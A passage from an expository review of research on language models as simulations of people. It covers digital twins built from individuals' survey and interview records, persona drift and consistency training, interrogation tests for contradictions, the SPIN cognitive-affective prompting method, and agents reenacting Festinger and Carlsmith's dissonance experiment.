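Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same individual from one experiment to another, as Oh and Gobet note. A model therefore could not learn a particular person's if-then patterns from either dataset, however well it used the instructions. Centaur can learn during a session that someone is cautious with gambles, but it has no data on how that person behaves in a memory test or a game against an opponent. This may be one reason it has done poorly as a base for digital twins.

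## Digital twins of particular people

Digital twins are built from data on far fewer people than Centaur's training data, but these data cover each person in much greater depth, with hundreds of answers or hours of conversation. If a model can learn how one person's behaviour varies, records like these should give it the best chance.

### How researchers build and score a twin

Most digital twins are made without any further training of the language model. Researchers collect a person's answers to many questions, put them into a prompt, and instruct the model to answer new questions as that person would. To test the twin, they leave some of the person's answers out of the prompt and compare them with the twin's answers to the same questions.

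A digital twin's answers will never perfectly match the person's, because people change their own answers, as they did with the repeated lottery questions. Researchers therefore compare a twin's accuracy with the person's test-retest consistency, which is how closely people repeat their earlier answers when asked again. If Priya repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her twin matches 72% of her original answers, the twin reproduces her answers 90% as well as she does.

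A twin can exceed this benchmark. Suppose Priya says yes to a question seven times in ten. Any two of her answers agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a twin that always says yes is right 70% of the time. A twin can also come close to the benchmark without using any information about Priya if nearly everyone answers as she does.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views. Participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

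The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about opinions and circumstances. Twins given both interview and survey data chose the person's answer 72.8% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Twins given only demographic details, such as age and race, scored 60.4%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%.

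The other main source of twins is Twin-2K-500, a set of answers from over 2,000 people to over 500 questions, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published in *Database Report*. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves. But both projects tested their twins on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

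### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, the final version of that mega-study, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, designed 19 studies, some with previously unpublished material, and registered its plans in advance. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the original panel took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, with each person's full record in the prompt.

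The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the study also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did so too.

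| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, given the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| People repeating their own answers | 0.817 | – |

The last figure comes from earlier questions to the same panel, so it is only a rough standard for the new ones. Even so, an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 covered 56% of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency without knowing anything about the person, and the full record raised this only to 63%. The difference in accuracy between the full record and the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

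The full record did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but their answers now show which person feels less in control.

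A correlation of 0.2 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini did no better than GPT-4.1, whose correlation reached 0.23 when the researchers turned off the randomness in its word choice.

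### Twins that resemble each other too closely

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A company that surveyed the twins would overestimate how much its customers agree with each other, much as it would if it used models that predict one answer for a divided group.

Less spread isn't always a fault, however. A forecaster who knows little about each person should keep every guess close to the average. Let k be the spread of the twins' answers as a share of the spread of people's answers, and let r be the correlation between the two. If the twins get the average right, their squared error, compared with that of giving everyone the average answer, is

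relative error = 1 + k² − 2kr

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the Columbia data and found that k, the twins' spread relative to people's, was typically 0.63. With r at 0.2, the relative error is about 1.14, so the twins predict individuals less accurately than the average would. The error is smallest when k equals r, which would mean cutting the twins' spread to a fifth of people's. The twins therefore vary too little to represent a population but too much to predict individuals well, because most of their variation doesn't match the real differences between people.

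### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also searched their results for systematic errors and describe five. They had not planned these analyses, so the evidence for the errors is weaker than for the main results.

Twins' answers stay too close to the default answer the model gives when it has no information about the person. On average, a twin's answer was 0.175 of the scale from that default but 0.252 from its own human's answer. Twins' answers are also stereotyped, since twins given the full record were even closer, at 0.132, to twins given only demographic facts. These distances somewhat exaggerate the problem, because all the twins come from one model and share its biases, while people's answers contain day-to-day noise that no twin could match.

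Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The fourth distortion was a bias towards certain opinions. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they modelled.

The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, the tendency to answer as someone better informed and more logical than the real person would. Models similarly overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles, but the error is more surprising in a twin. Each person's record included 85 questions on cognitive ability, so the prompt contained evidence of what that person got wrong. The twins still tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions and better intuition about numbers than the people they represented.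 They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one product makes people more likely to choose the better version.

Digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in an unpublished design. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 was trained on text about the classic result. A researcher who tested twins only on textbook biases could therefore wrongly conclude that they make human mistakes in general.

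Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested other models on the original Twin-2K-500 experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a 2026 model, reproduced 11 of the 16 biases the human panel had shown, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. In one task, people guess a series of outcomes, and the best strategy is to guess the most common outcome every time. Every model's twins did this, compared with only 30% of people.

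Other results show how hard it is for a model to answer as if it lacked knowledge. One question asked how many African countries there are, after mentioning a high or low number that usually pulls people's estimates towards it. Twins running on three of the models ignored the number and gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model.

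### The four parts of an answer

The Columbia results show that twins miss much of what distinguishes one person from another, but they leave open whether anything could have predicted it. Some of what they missed may simply have been noise. To find out, Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the item + the person's general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

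An item is a single survey question. A person's general tendency is how far their answers usually lie above or below other people's. The person-by-item signal is the repeatable part of a person's answer to one question that neither the average answer nor their general tendency explains. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate, from 0 to 100, how much they enjoy parties and how strongly they support a higher fuel tax.

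| Person and item | Average for the item | General tendency | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, parties | 60 | +10 | +15 | −5 | 80 |
| Ana, fuel tax | 40 | +10 | −15 | −5 | 30 |
| Ben, parties | 60 | −10 | −15 | +5 | 40 |
| Ben, fuel tax | 40 | −10 | +15 | +5 | 50 |

Researchers see only the last column and have to infer the rest from it. To remove the noise, they ask everyone the same questions twice and keep the part of the answers that repeats. Without the noise, Ana's answers are 85 and 35. Subtracting the item averages leaves +25 and −5, whose average of +10 is her general tendency. Subtracting that tendency leaves +15 and −15, which is her person-by-item signal.

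A model given only the item averages predicts 60 and 40 for both people. A model also given each person's general tendency predicts 70 and 50 for Ana, and 50 and 30 for Ben. It correctly predicts that Ana enjoys parties more than Ben does, but wrongly predicts that she also supports the tax more. The model needs the person-by-item signal to predict that she supports the tax less than Ben does.

### How much of a person the twins capture

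Across 133 items from the Columbia studies, the twins' average answers correlated with the people's average answers at 0.774. The twins therefore predicted well which questions get high answers and which get low ones. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human average for each item from both sets of answers, the twins explained only 4.44% of the remaining variation. Predicting each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers scored 76.9 out of 100 for accuracy, while the twins scored 75.8.

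That comparison shows that a good accuracy score reveals little about individuals, but it favours the averages, which come from people who had already answered the question. A researcher with a new question wouldn't have them. The twins' answers also contained some information about the individuals they modelled. When the researchers randomly reassigned those answers to other people 10,000 times, the share of variation explained never rose above 0.04%.

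Measuring the noise requires repeated answers, which the Columbia studies lack. In Twin-2K-500, people answered 49 suitable items twice, about four weeks apart. The table divides the variation around the item averages into stable parts and noise, and shows how much of each stable part can be recovered from the twins' answers or from the person's own earlier answers. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

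| Part of the answer | Share of the variation | Recovered by the twins | Recovered from the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 31.6% | 87.7% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10.2% | 57.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Noise therefore can't explain the twins' poor performance. More than 60% of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is stable over a month, and most of that stable part is specific to the question. The twins recovered a tenth of this question-specific part and about a third of the general tendency, which makes up the rest. The earlier answers also contain noise.

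Either the records lack the necessary information or the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records and explained 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins, so the records contain more useful information than the model used. But the regression used other participants' answers to each test question, which the twins didn't have. The regression also left most of the stable variation unexplained, which suggests that the records lack some of the necessary information too.

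Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made the Columbia twins' answers vary almost as much as people's, but did not make them more accurate. The typical spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of people's, while the person-by-item signal they recovered (how a particular person differs on a particular question) fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation. A group of twins can therefore disagree about as much as real people do even when most of the opinions are assigned to the wrong people.

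### Why survey items aren't situations

Mischel and Shoda did a similar subtraction with the children at the summer camp. Replacing two survey items with the situations "when a peer teases him" and "when an adult warns him" turns the person-by-item signal into an if-then pattern. That signal comes closest of the four parts of an answer to context-dependent behaviour, since a person's general tendency is by definition the same in every situation.

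But Ana gave both ratings in the same setting, probably alone in front of a screen, and only the topic changed, so they don't show her behaving differently in two settings. A person who reliably likes jazz and dislikes coriander has stable tastes, but we can't infer from them whether she is bold with strangers and timid with her boss. Some of the signal may come from how people read the questions rather than from the topic, because people who interpret an ambiguous question differently will keep answering it differently. Surveys also record what people say about themselves, which can differ from what they do, as LaPiere found with hotels.

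An item can approximate a situation by describing it, for instance by asking whether someone would correct a friend's mistake and then whether they would correct their manager's. A better test would observe the person in both settings. A twin that recovers little of the person-by-item signal would probably do badly on that test, and even one that recovers a lot might fail.

Zhang and Ma built twins of people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept the questions the same but told the twins the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly affected how well they predicted people's answers. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. The twins may have failed to adjust, or the circumstances may have mattered little for these questions.

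### What helps a twin

Twins do much better when the person's record is relevant to the question. In Twin-2K-500, ten items asked whether people supported particular policies. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on these items, but less than 1% on the 29 items outside the policy task. Someone's party, religion and income help predict what they think of a policy, but the record may contain little that helps predict how they will respond to an unusual experiment.

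Zhang and Ma found the same with personality questions. Twins given only the information most relevant to personality predicted people's answers nearly as well as twins given the full record. Relevance also mattered in Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues' *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six Llama and Qwen models on American and German surveys. Choosing the five facts that correlated most strongly with the target question worked better than having the model select the facts. Personas helped most on questions that divided people. But the researchers scored predictions for whole populations, so these results may not hold for individuals.

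*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the highest correlations. It built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. With more of each person's answers in the prompt, the correlation for one version of Qwen 3 rose from 0.27 to 0.50, and the best version reached 0.59. At that level, the twins would put about 70% of pairs of people in the right order. Giving the model a person's full record raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over giving it no information about them, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia studies.

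Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew the test questions at random from the questionnaire that supplied the records. More than half of them concerned work, migration or housing, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a person's life constrain each other closely. If a woman's record says that she is retired, a twin can predict her answers to several questions about her job without any information about her character.

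The new results from Park and colleagues are a stronger argument for twins, because many of their questions were about opinions. Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys beat always guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, so these twins did more than follow the averages. They agreed with their own human 73% of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with their human 61% of the time and with the simulation 75% of the time. The richer records also roughly halved seven of the eight distortions measured, including the lack of spread.

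Newer models may explain part of the improvement over the Columbia study, but the tasks also differed. The interviews contained direct answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four tenths. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and another owns a stake in it, although they collected the data before the company existed. The interviews are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test.

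Even weak information about who will score higher than whom can be useful. Peng and colleagues found that a conventional statistical model needed real answers from about 180 people to match the correlation the twins achieved without any. A rough ranking might be enough for a company choosing whom to invite to a trial, but a twin that negotiates on someone's behalf needs to be right about that person in particular and stay in character throughout a conversation.

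### Generosity in public and in private

In the study by Park and colleagues, richer records reduced every distortion except hyper-rationality. Participants played five games for a few dollars of real money, deciding how much to share, whether to trust a partner and whether to cooperate. Two-hour interviews about people's lives did not help Claude Opus 5.5 predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

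Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among self-interested people than among generous ones. Two people might therefore give equally when others are watching, although only one would give as much in private. Both could sincerely tell an interviewer that they believe in sharing. For their digital twins to reflect this difference, they would probably need records of how each person behaved with and without an audience.

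## Simulated characters in different situations

Many simulations need only a believable character, such as a patient for a trainee therapist or a pupil for a trainee teacher, rather than a copy of a real person. The model usually has only a persona to work from. If the character's behaviour changes during the simulation, it can be hard to tell whether the model is playing the character well or badly.

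Suppose a persona describes Leo as outspoken. He spends a simulated evening arguing with his friends, then begins to agree with everything they say, though nothing has changed his mood. This is drift, in which a character loses its described traits for no reason. If Leo instead argues with his friends but holds his tongue whenever his manager is in the room, he may have an if-then pattern. One can tell the two apart by having the manager leave and checking whether Leo starts arguing again, which he would not do if he had drifted. Researchers have mostly measured how much characters change, without returning them to the first situation.

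### Steady questionnaires and fading behaviour

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in December 2025. The models played office workers with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each character talked about its workday for 18 turns with a neutral partner who only asked questions. At three points, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire as the character, and three language models rated the character from the transcript without seeing the persona. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

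The self-reports of characters with strong ADHD barely changed, averaging 28.2 after 6 turns and 28.4 after 18, but observers' ratings of them fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Characters with moderate ADHD also gave steady self-reports while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.4 points. For strong ADHD, the fall in observers' ratings ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

A steady self-report is weak evidence that a model has stayed in character, because the persona is still in its prompt when it fills in the questionnaire. The fading behaviour is harder to interpret. The models may have slipped back towards the agreeable, well-organised manner that their training rewards. The conversation may also have moved to topics that gave the character little chance to seem distracted, or the raters may have judged longer transcripts differently.

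A follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, makes the last explanation unlikely. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played pupils in nine-turn conversations, and the raters saw only the latest three turns for each rating. In open conversation, the observed signs of strong ADHD still fell by 4.0 points. But when fixed questions took the pupil through a lecture, group work and homework, they fell by only 0.1 points.

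Much of the apparent drift may therefore have been a lack of opportunity to show the trait, since a pupil who can't sit through a lecture may seem ordinary when chatting about lunch. The fixed questions could also have prompted the model to show traits it was about to drop. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues accept that such questions may mechanically bring out the behaviour being measured. Raters could separate these explanations by noting each moment in an open conversation when the trait might have shown and counting how often it did.

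### Personality scores after a divorce

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard personality questionnaire, described a new situation for the character, and gave them the questionnaire again. The 12 situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as getting married or losing a job. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), each with a maximum score of 60.

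The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, all since superseded, and two systems that run GPT-4o-mini as an agent. When GPT-4o-mini simulated characters who went through a divorce, their extraversion fell by 10.3 points and their neuroticism rose by 11.6. Characters simulated with AutoGen, one of the agent systems, dropped 16 to 18 points in conscientiousness after either losing a job or graduating.

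The prompt for the second questionnaire included the model's earlier scores and instructed it to immerse itself fully in the situation, which might "subtly influence" its thoughts. A model could take this as a strong hint that its answers should change.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models often overreact to life events compared with people, but their published figures conflict. They report that Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points after negative events, yet in their comparison with people, Claude's average change for divorce is 0.07, close to the human figure of 0.05. They also report that Claude's scores rose by over 7 points in a bar, but its average change there is 0.03 in the comparison table. Because of these conflicts, the benchmark is better evidence that the answers change than of how much they change.

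In a further test, GPT-4o-mini played characters with preset traits. After a divorce, very calm characters became more neurotic by up to 6.2 points, but very anxious ones became less neurotic by 2.7. It seems unlikely that divorce generally makes anxious people calmer. Both groups moved towards the middle of the scale, which would also happen if the new situation had weakened the persona. The most anxious characters also started at about 55 out of 60, so they had little room to rise.

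The human figures in PTCBench are averages from earlier studies, with no record of how any one person's answers changed. Divorce devastates some people and relieves others, and these figures can't be used to test whether a simulation captures that difference.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such changes. It draws on Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is often, but not always, outgoing. On this view, a model that expresses the same persona differently in different contexts may be showing human-like flexibility. But random variation would also produce a distribution, so the changes would count as a pattern only if they recurred in the same situations.

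### Training a character to stay the same

Other researchers have tried to remove the variation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned about simulated patients who start out depressed and become cheerful after a few exchanges, and simulated pupils who adopt whatever learning style suits the teacher. They measured consistency in three ways:

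- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit its persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict nothing the character has said before.
- Question-and-answer consistency is how often the conversation and the persona give the same answers to questions about the character.

They used the first measure for training. For a conversation in which the character speaks T lines,

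score = (1/T) × Σ J(persona, line t)

Here J is 1 if the judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, rates the line as consistent with the persona, and 0 if not. On this measure, the judge agreed with human raters in 75% of cases for casual chat and 90% for lessons.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Here, Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, played the character. The judge scored each line as it came, and the score served as the reward. Training raised the model's consistency by 58.5% in casual chat, 20.6% in lessons and 37.6% in therapy sessions, more than two other training methods did. In earlier tests, 62%, 82% and 66% of the same model's lines in these settings had fitted the persona. If those were the starting points, about 98%, 99% and 90% of its lines fitted after training.

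Scores this high leave little room for realistic inconsistency. Suppose Leo's persona says only that he is outspoken, and he speaks ten lines, two of them in front of his manager. A strict judge gives him 0.8 if he goes quiet for those two lines and 1 if he argues with his manager too, so training pushes him towards arguing with everyone. He would not lose points for going quiet if the persona mentioned it, but a short description leaves out most of how a person behaves in particular settings.

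Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective. A simulated patient who never feels better is also poor practice for a trainee. The reward includes no data on how real patients change during a session, so it can't distinguish a sudden cure from a small, believable improvement.

Writing the exceptions into a longer persona might help, but extra detail can also make a simulation worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart personas were in a model's internal representations. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 for personas with only an age and a gender to 5.9 for the most detailed ones. The simple personas also predicted users' behaviour better, with 61.8% accuracy against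 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles. Park and colleagues, by contrast, got better digital twins from richer records. Those records came from real individuals, whereas a customer profile describes a type of customer.

### Questioning characters and real people

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) put 63 people and 80 simulated characters through the same 50-question interrogation to see how often they contradicted themselves. The method came from a declassified report on the Hungarian secret police, and later questions built on earlier answers. One character said that its spouse had died in 2004 and that their wedding was in 2018. Checking each answer against the persona could easily miss this contradiction.

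The table shows the results for people and four of the eight groups of characters.

| Who answered | Answers that contradicted nothing earlier | Answers with real content |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% |
| Nemotron personas | 97% | 71% |
| Twin-2K-500 twins | 98% | 38% |
| Model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues | 96% | 20% |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% |

People contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers, slightly more often than five of the eight groups of characters did. A simulation that never contradicts itself is less like a person in this respect. Part of the gap could be because people gave fuller answers, which contained more statements they could contradict.

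The model trained for consistency rarely contradicted itself, but four fifths of its answers were evasive or irrelevant. Its reward may have encouraged this, because a vague line can fit the persona perfectly and the reward formula doesn't require it to answer the question. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test the same model before its training, and it is far smaller than Gemini 3 Flash, which ran five of the other groups, so its size could explain much of the result. When the researchers asked it the same basic questions about itself in a new conversation, only 31% of its answers matched.

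Kim and colleagues count only factual contradictions, such as a changed birth year. They leave out personality and preferences because someone can be an extravert and still like staying at home. Their test therefore doesn't penalise if-then patterns and can't detect them.

### The cognitive-affective model

Mischel and Shoda proposed a cognitive-affective model to explain how one stable personality can produce different behaviour in different situations. In this model, a person has a network of expectations, feelings, goals, plans and ways of interpreting situations, and the links in the network change slowly. A situation activates some parts of the network, which activate or suppress others, and the person's behaviour results from the parts that are active.

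A man may be loud with his friends and silent at work. Among friends, he expects people to enjoy his stories, which activates his wish to entertain. In a meeting, he sees his colleagues as judges and expects them to remember his mistakes, which activates his anxiety and his plan to say nothing. He has all of these expectations and goals in both settings, but each setting activates different ones. A model that represents what he expects from each audience may therefore be able to predict both behaviours.

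Some researchers now build this idea into simulations. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) steers a model's personality according to the situation. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SPIN, a method that uses only prompts.

### Three steps from a profile to a decision

SPIN calls the same language model in three separate steps and restricts what it sees in each one.

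1. The model reads a participant's profile, without knowing what the experiment will be. It scores five traits, such as sensitivity to fairness and aversion to uncertainty, from 0 to 1. It also writes a few rules that link a trigger to a tendency, each with a strength.
2. The model reads these traits and rules together with the situation, but no longer sees the profile. It notes which rules the situation triggers and scores six temporary states, including trust, inner conflict and perceived risk of exploitation. It then lists reasons for and against cooperating.
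3. The model reads the temporary states, the reasons and the question, and makes the decision. It sees neither the profile nor the traits.

The second step runs again for every new situation, while the traits and rules stay fixed. The participant's personality can affect the decision only through the temporary states.

Deng and colleagues publish the output for a simulated student, participant 10, who plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 85 and the other 25, so a player always scores higher by competing. The first step describes the student as accommodating. Her strongest published rules are a social-norm rule (strength 0.8) and a tendency to react badly to unfair treatment (strength 0.7).

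| | Opponent has competed | Opponent has cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about fairness | The opponent has treated her unfairly | Competing would be unfair to the opponent |
| Trust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Perceived risk of exploitation | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Drive to protect herself | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Concern for others | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Decision | Compete | Cooperate |

The same concern for fairness leads her to compete in one case and cooperate in the other, much as the cognitive-affective model would predict. She also cooperates when she doesn't know what the opponent has done.

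The character's written reasons are less convincing than the scores. When the opponent has competed, one of her listed reasons for cooperating is that reciprocity suggests "matching" the competitive move, which is a reason to compete. The model evidently had to fill in a required field and had no suitable reason to give. The states may still shape the decision, but they aren't a reliable account of someone's thinking.

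### How well SPIN matches groups of people

Deng and colleagues tested SPIN on two famous sets of experiments. Shafir and Tversky's (1992) concern decisions under uncertainty and include the prisoner's dilemma. Prentice and Miller's (1993) compare how comfortable students are with campus drinking and how comfortable they think other students are. SPIN was compared with a list of demographic facts and a life story, each with and without chain-of-thought. Most components of the score work like the accuracy measure for the Columbia twins, except that they compare whole groups. For example, if 60% of simulated participants and 80% of human participants pay for a piece of information, the score is 0.8. The table gives averages over both sets of experiments.

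| Model | No description of the participant | Best alternative | SPIN without temporary states | Full SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.704 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.818 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.821 |

SPIN had the highest average with all four models. The step that infers temporary states accounts for all of SPIN's advantage over the best alternative with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, and for more than half of it with the other two. Leaving out the first step lowered the average less, by 0.021 to 0.033. Letting the model write free-form notes instead of using the fixed traits and states lowered the average for every model, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the gains.

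But the comparison favoured the fixed list, because Deng and colleagues chose its traits and states to cover the main sources of variation in the kinds of task they were testing, and prompted the model in the second step to assess trust, exploitation and the gains from cooperating. Like the reminders in the SimpleToM study, this may work by directing the model to what matters. The same list might not help in a situation about grief or boredom. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of both sets of experiments, although the prompts left out the results.

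SPIN doesn't always restore the variety of a group either. One of the tasks is Newcomb's problem, in which players decide whether to take one box or two after a computer has predicted their choice. Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly 0.650 on it with SPIN and with all five other methods, most likely because its simulated participants all made the same choice every time.

### One person in several situations

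SPIN's scores compare groups, so they don't measure whether participant 10 behaves like any particular student. Deng and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee faithful simulation of individuals and list tests on individual participants as future work. Their published examples suggest that such a test would be hard to pass. Five simulated participants have identical scores for sensitivity to fairness (0.7), sensitivity to norms (0.8) and reciprocity (0.6), and nearly identical scores for the other two traits. Their profiles probably contained too little information to tell them apart. SPIN may capture how a typical student's behaviour changes with the situation while giving almost everyone the same if-then pattern.

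Few datasets record how the same person behaves in different situations. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites a review of 52 articles on building personas with generative AI, none of which captured how one person varies. An earlier dataset, PANDORA, combined all of a Reddit user's posts into a single personality profile, which treats any variation between them as measurement error. The paper's dataset, Chameleon, measures the same users in several contexts, so researchers can separate a person's lasting traits from their momentary state. In its title, the paper concludes that "State Beats Trait" and that language models are "State-Blind".

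With records like these, researchers could give SPIN each person's profile and have it predict what that person did in several situations. They could then swap the profiles between people and repeat the predictions. If the swapped profiles predicted behaviour just as well, SPIN would have learned how situations affect people in general but nothing about how those effects differ between people.

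## People who contradict themselves

A man who is loud with his friends and silent at work isn't contradicting himself, because the two settings give him different reasons to speak. Someone who finds a job tedious and then tells a stranger it was fun does seem to contradict themselves. To predict what this person will think next, a model has to notice the conflict and work out how they will deal with it. A model faces a similar problem when a speaker's words conflict with what they mean.

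### Paid to lie

In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had 71 people do dull chores, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. A control group told no lie and got no money. Everyone later rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, report average ratings of 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 in the control group. The people paid $1 rated the work as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did, contrary to the obvious guess that better pay leaves people happier with the work.

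Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "the task was dull" and "I told someone it was fun". A $20 payment justified the lie, but people who lied for $1 had no such excuse and couldn't take the lie back, so they eased the discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

Other psychologists explained the result differently. Elliot Aronson thought that a conflict matters only if it threatens people's view of themselves as decent and competent. Daryl Bem thought no discomfort was necessary, because people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they infer someone else's. In this account, people apply inverse modelling to themselves and reason, "I said it was fun, and hardly for the money, so I must have liked it." Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*,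 point out that these theories often predict the same behaviour. A simulation that gives the right ratings could therefore have produced them through any of the processes these theories describe.

### Agents that noticed the conflict and did nothing

Dong and colleagues simulated the experiment with agents running on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. They compared a basic agent with versions that also had simulated moods, imagined future events or reflected on their own character. At first, no version reproduced the human result. The agents disliked the task about equally in all three groups, and more than people had. They acknowledged the dissonance in their written thoughts but did nothing to reduce it. Lying made them like the task even less, and some never considered the money.

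People can resent a task after lying about it, but the average participant in the 1959 experiment did not. Dong and colleagues therefore changed the prompts to let agents choose how to relieve the dissonance. They also gave the agents a rule: "An activity is either meaningful or can earn an appropriate amount of money", and otherwise isn't worth doing. The table shows the results with these changes.

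| Rating | No payment | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, people | −0.45 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Enjoyment, basic agents | −4.3 | −3.7 | −3.8 |
| Enjoyment, full agents | −3.8 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Amount learned (0 to 10), people | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Amount learned (0 to 10), full agents | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

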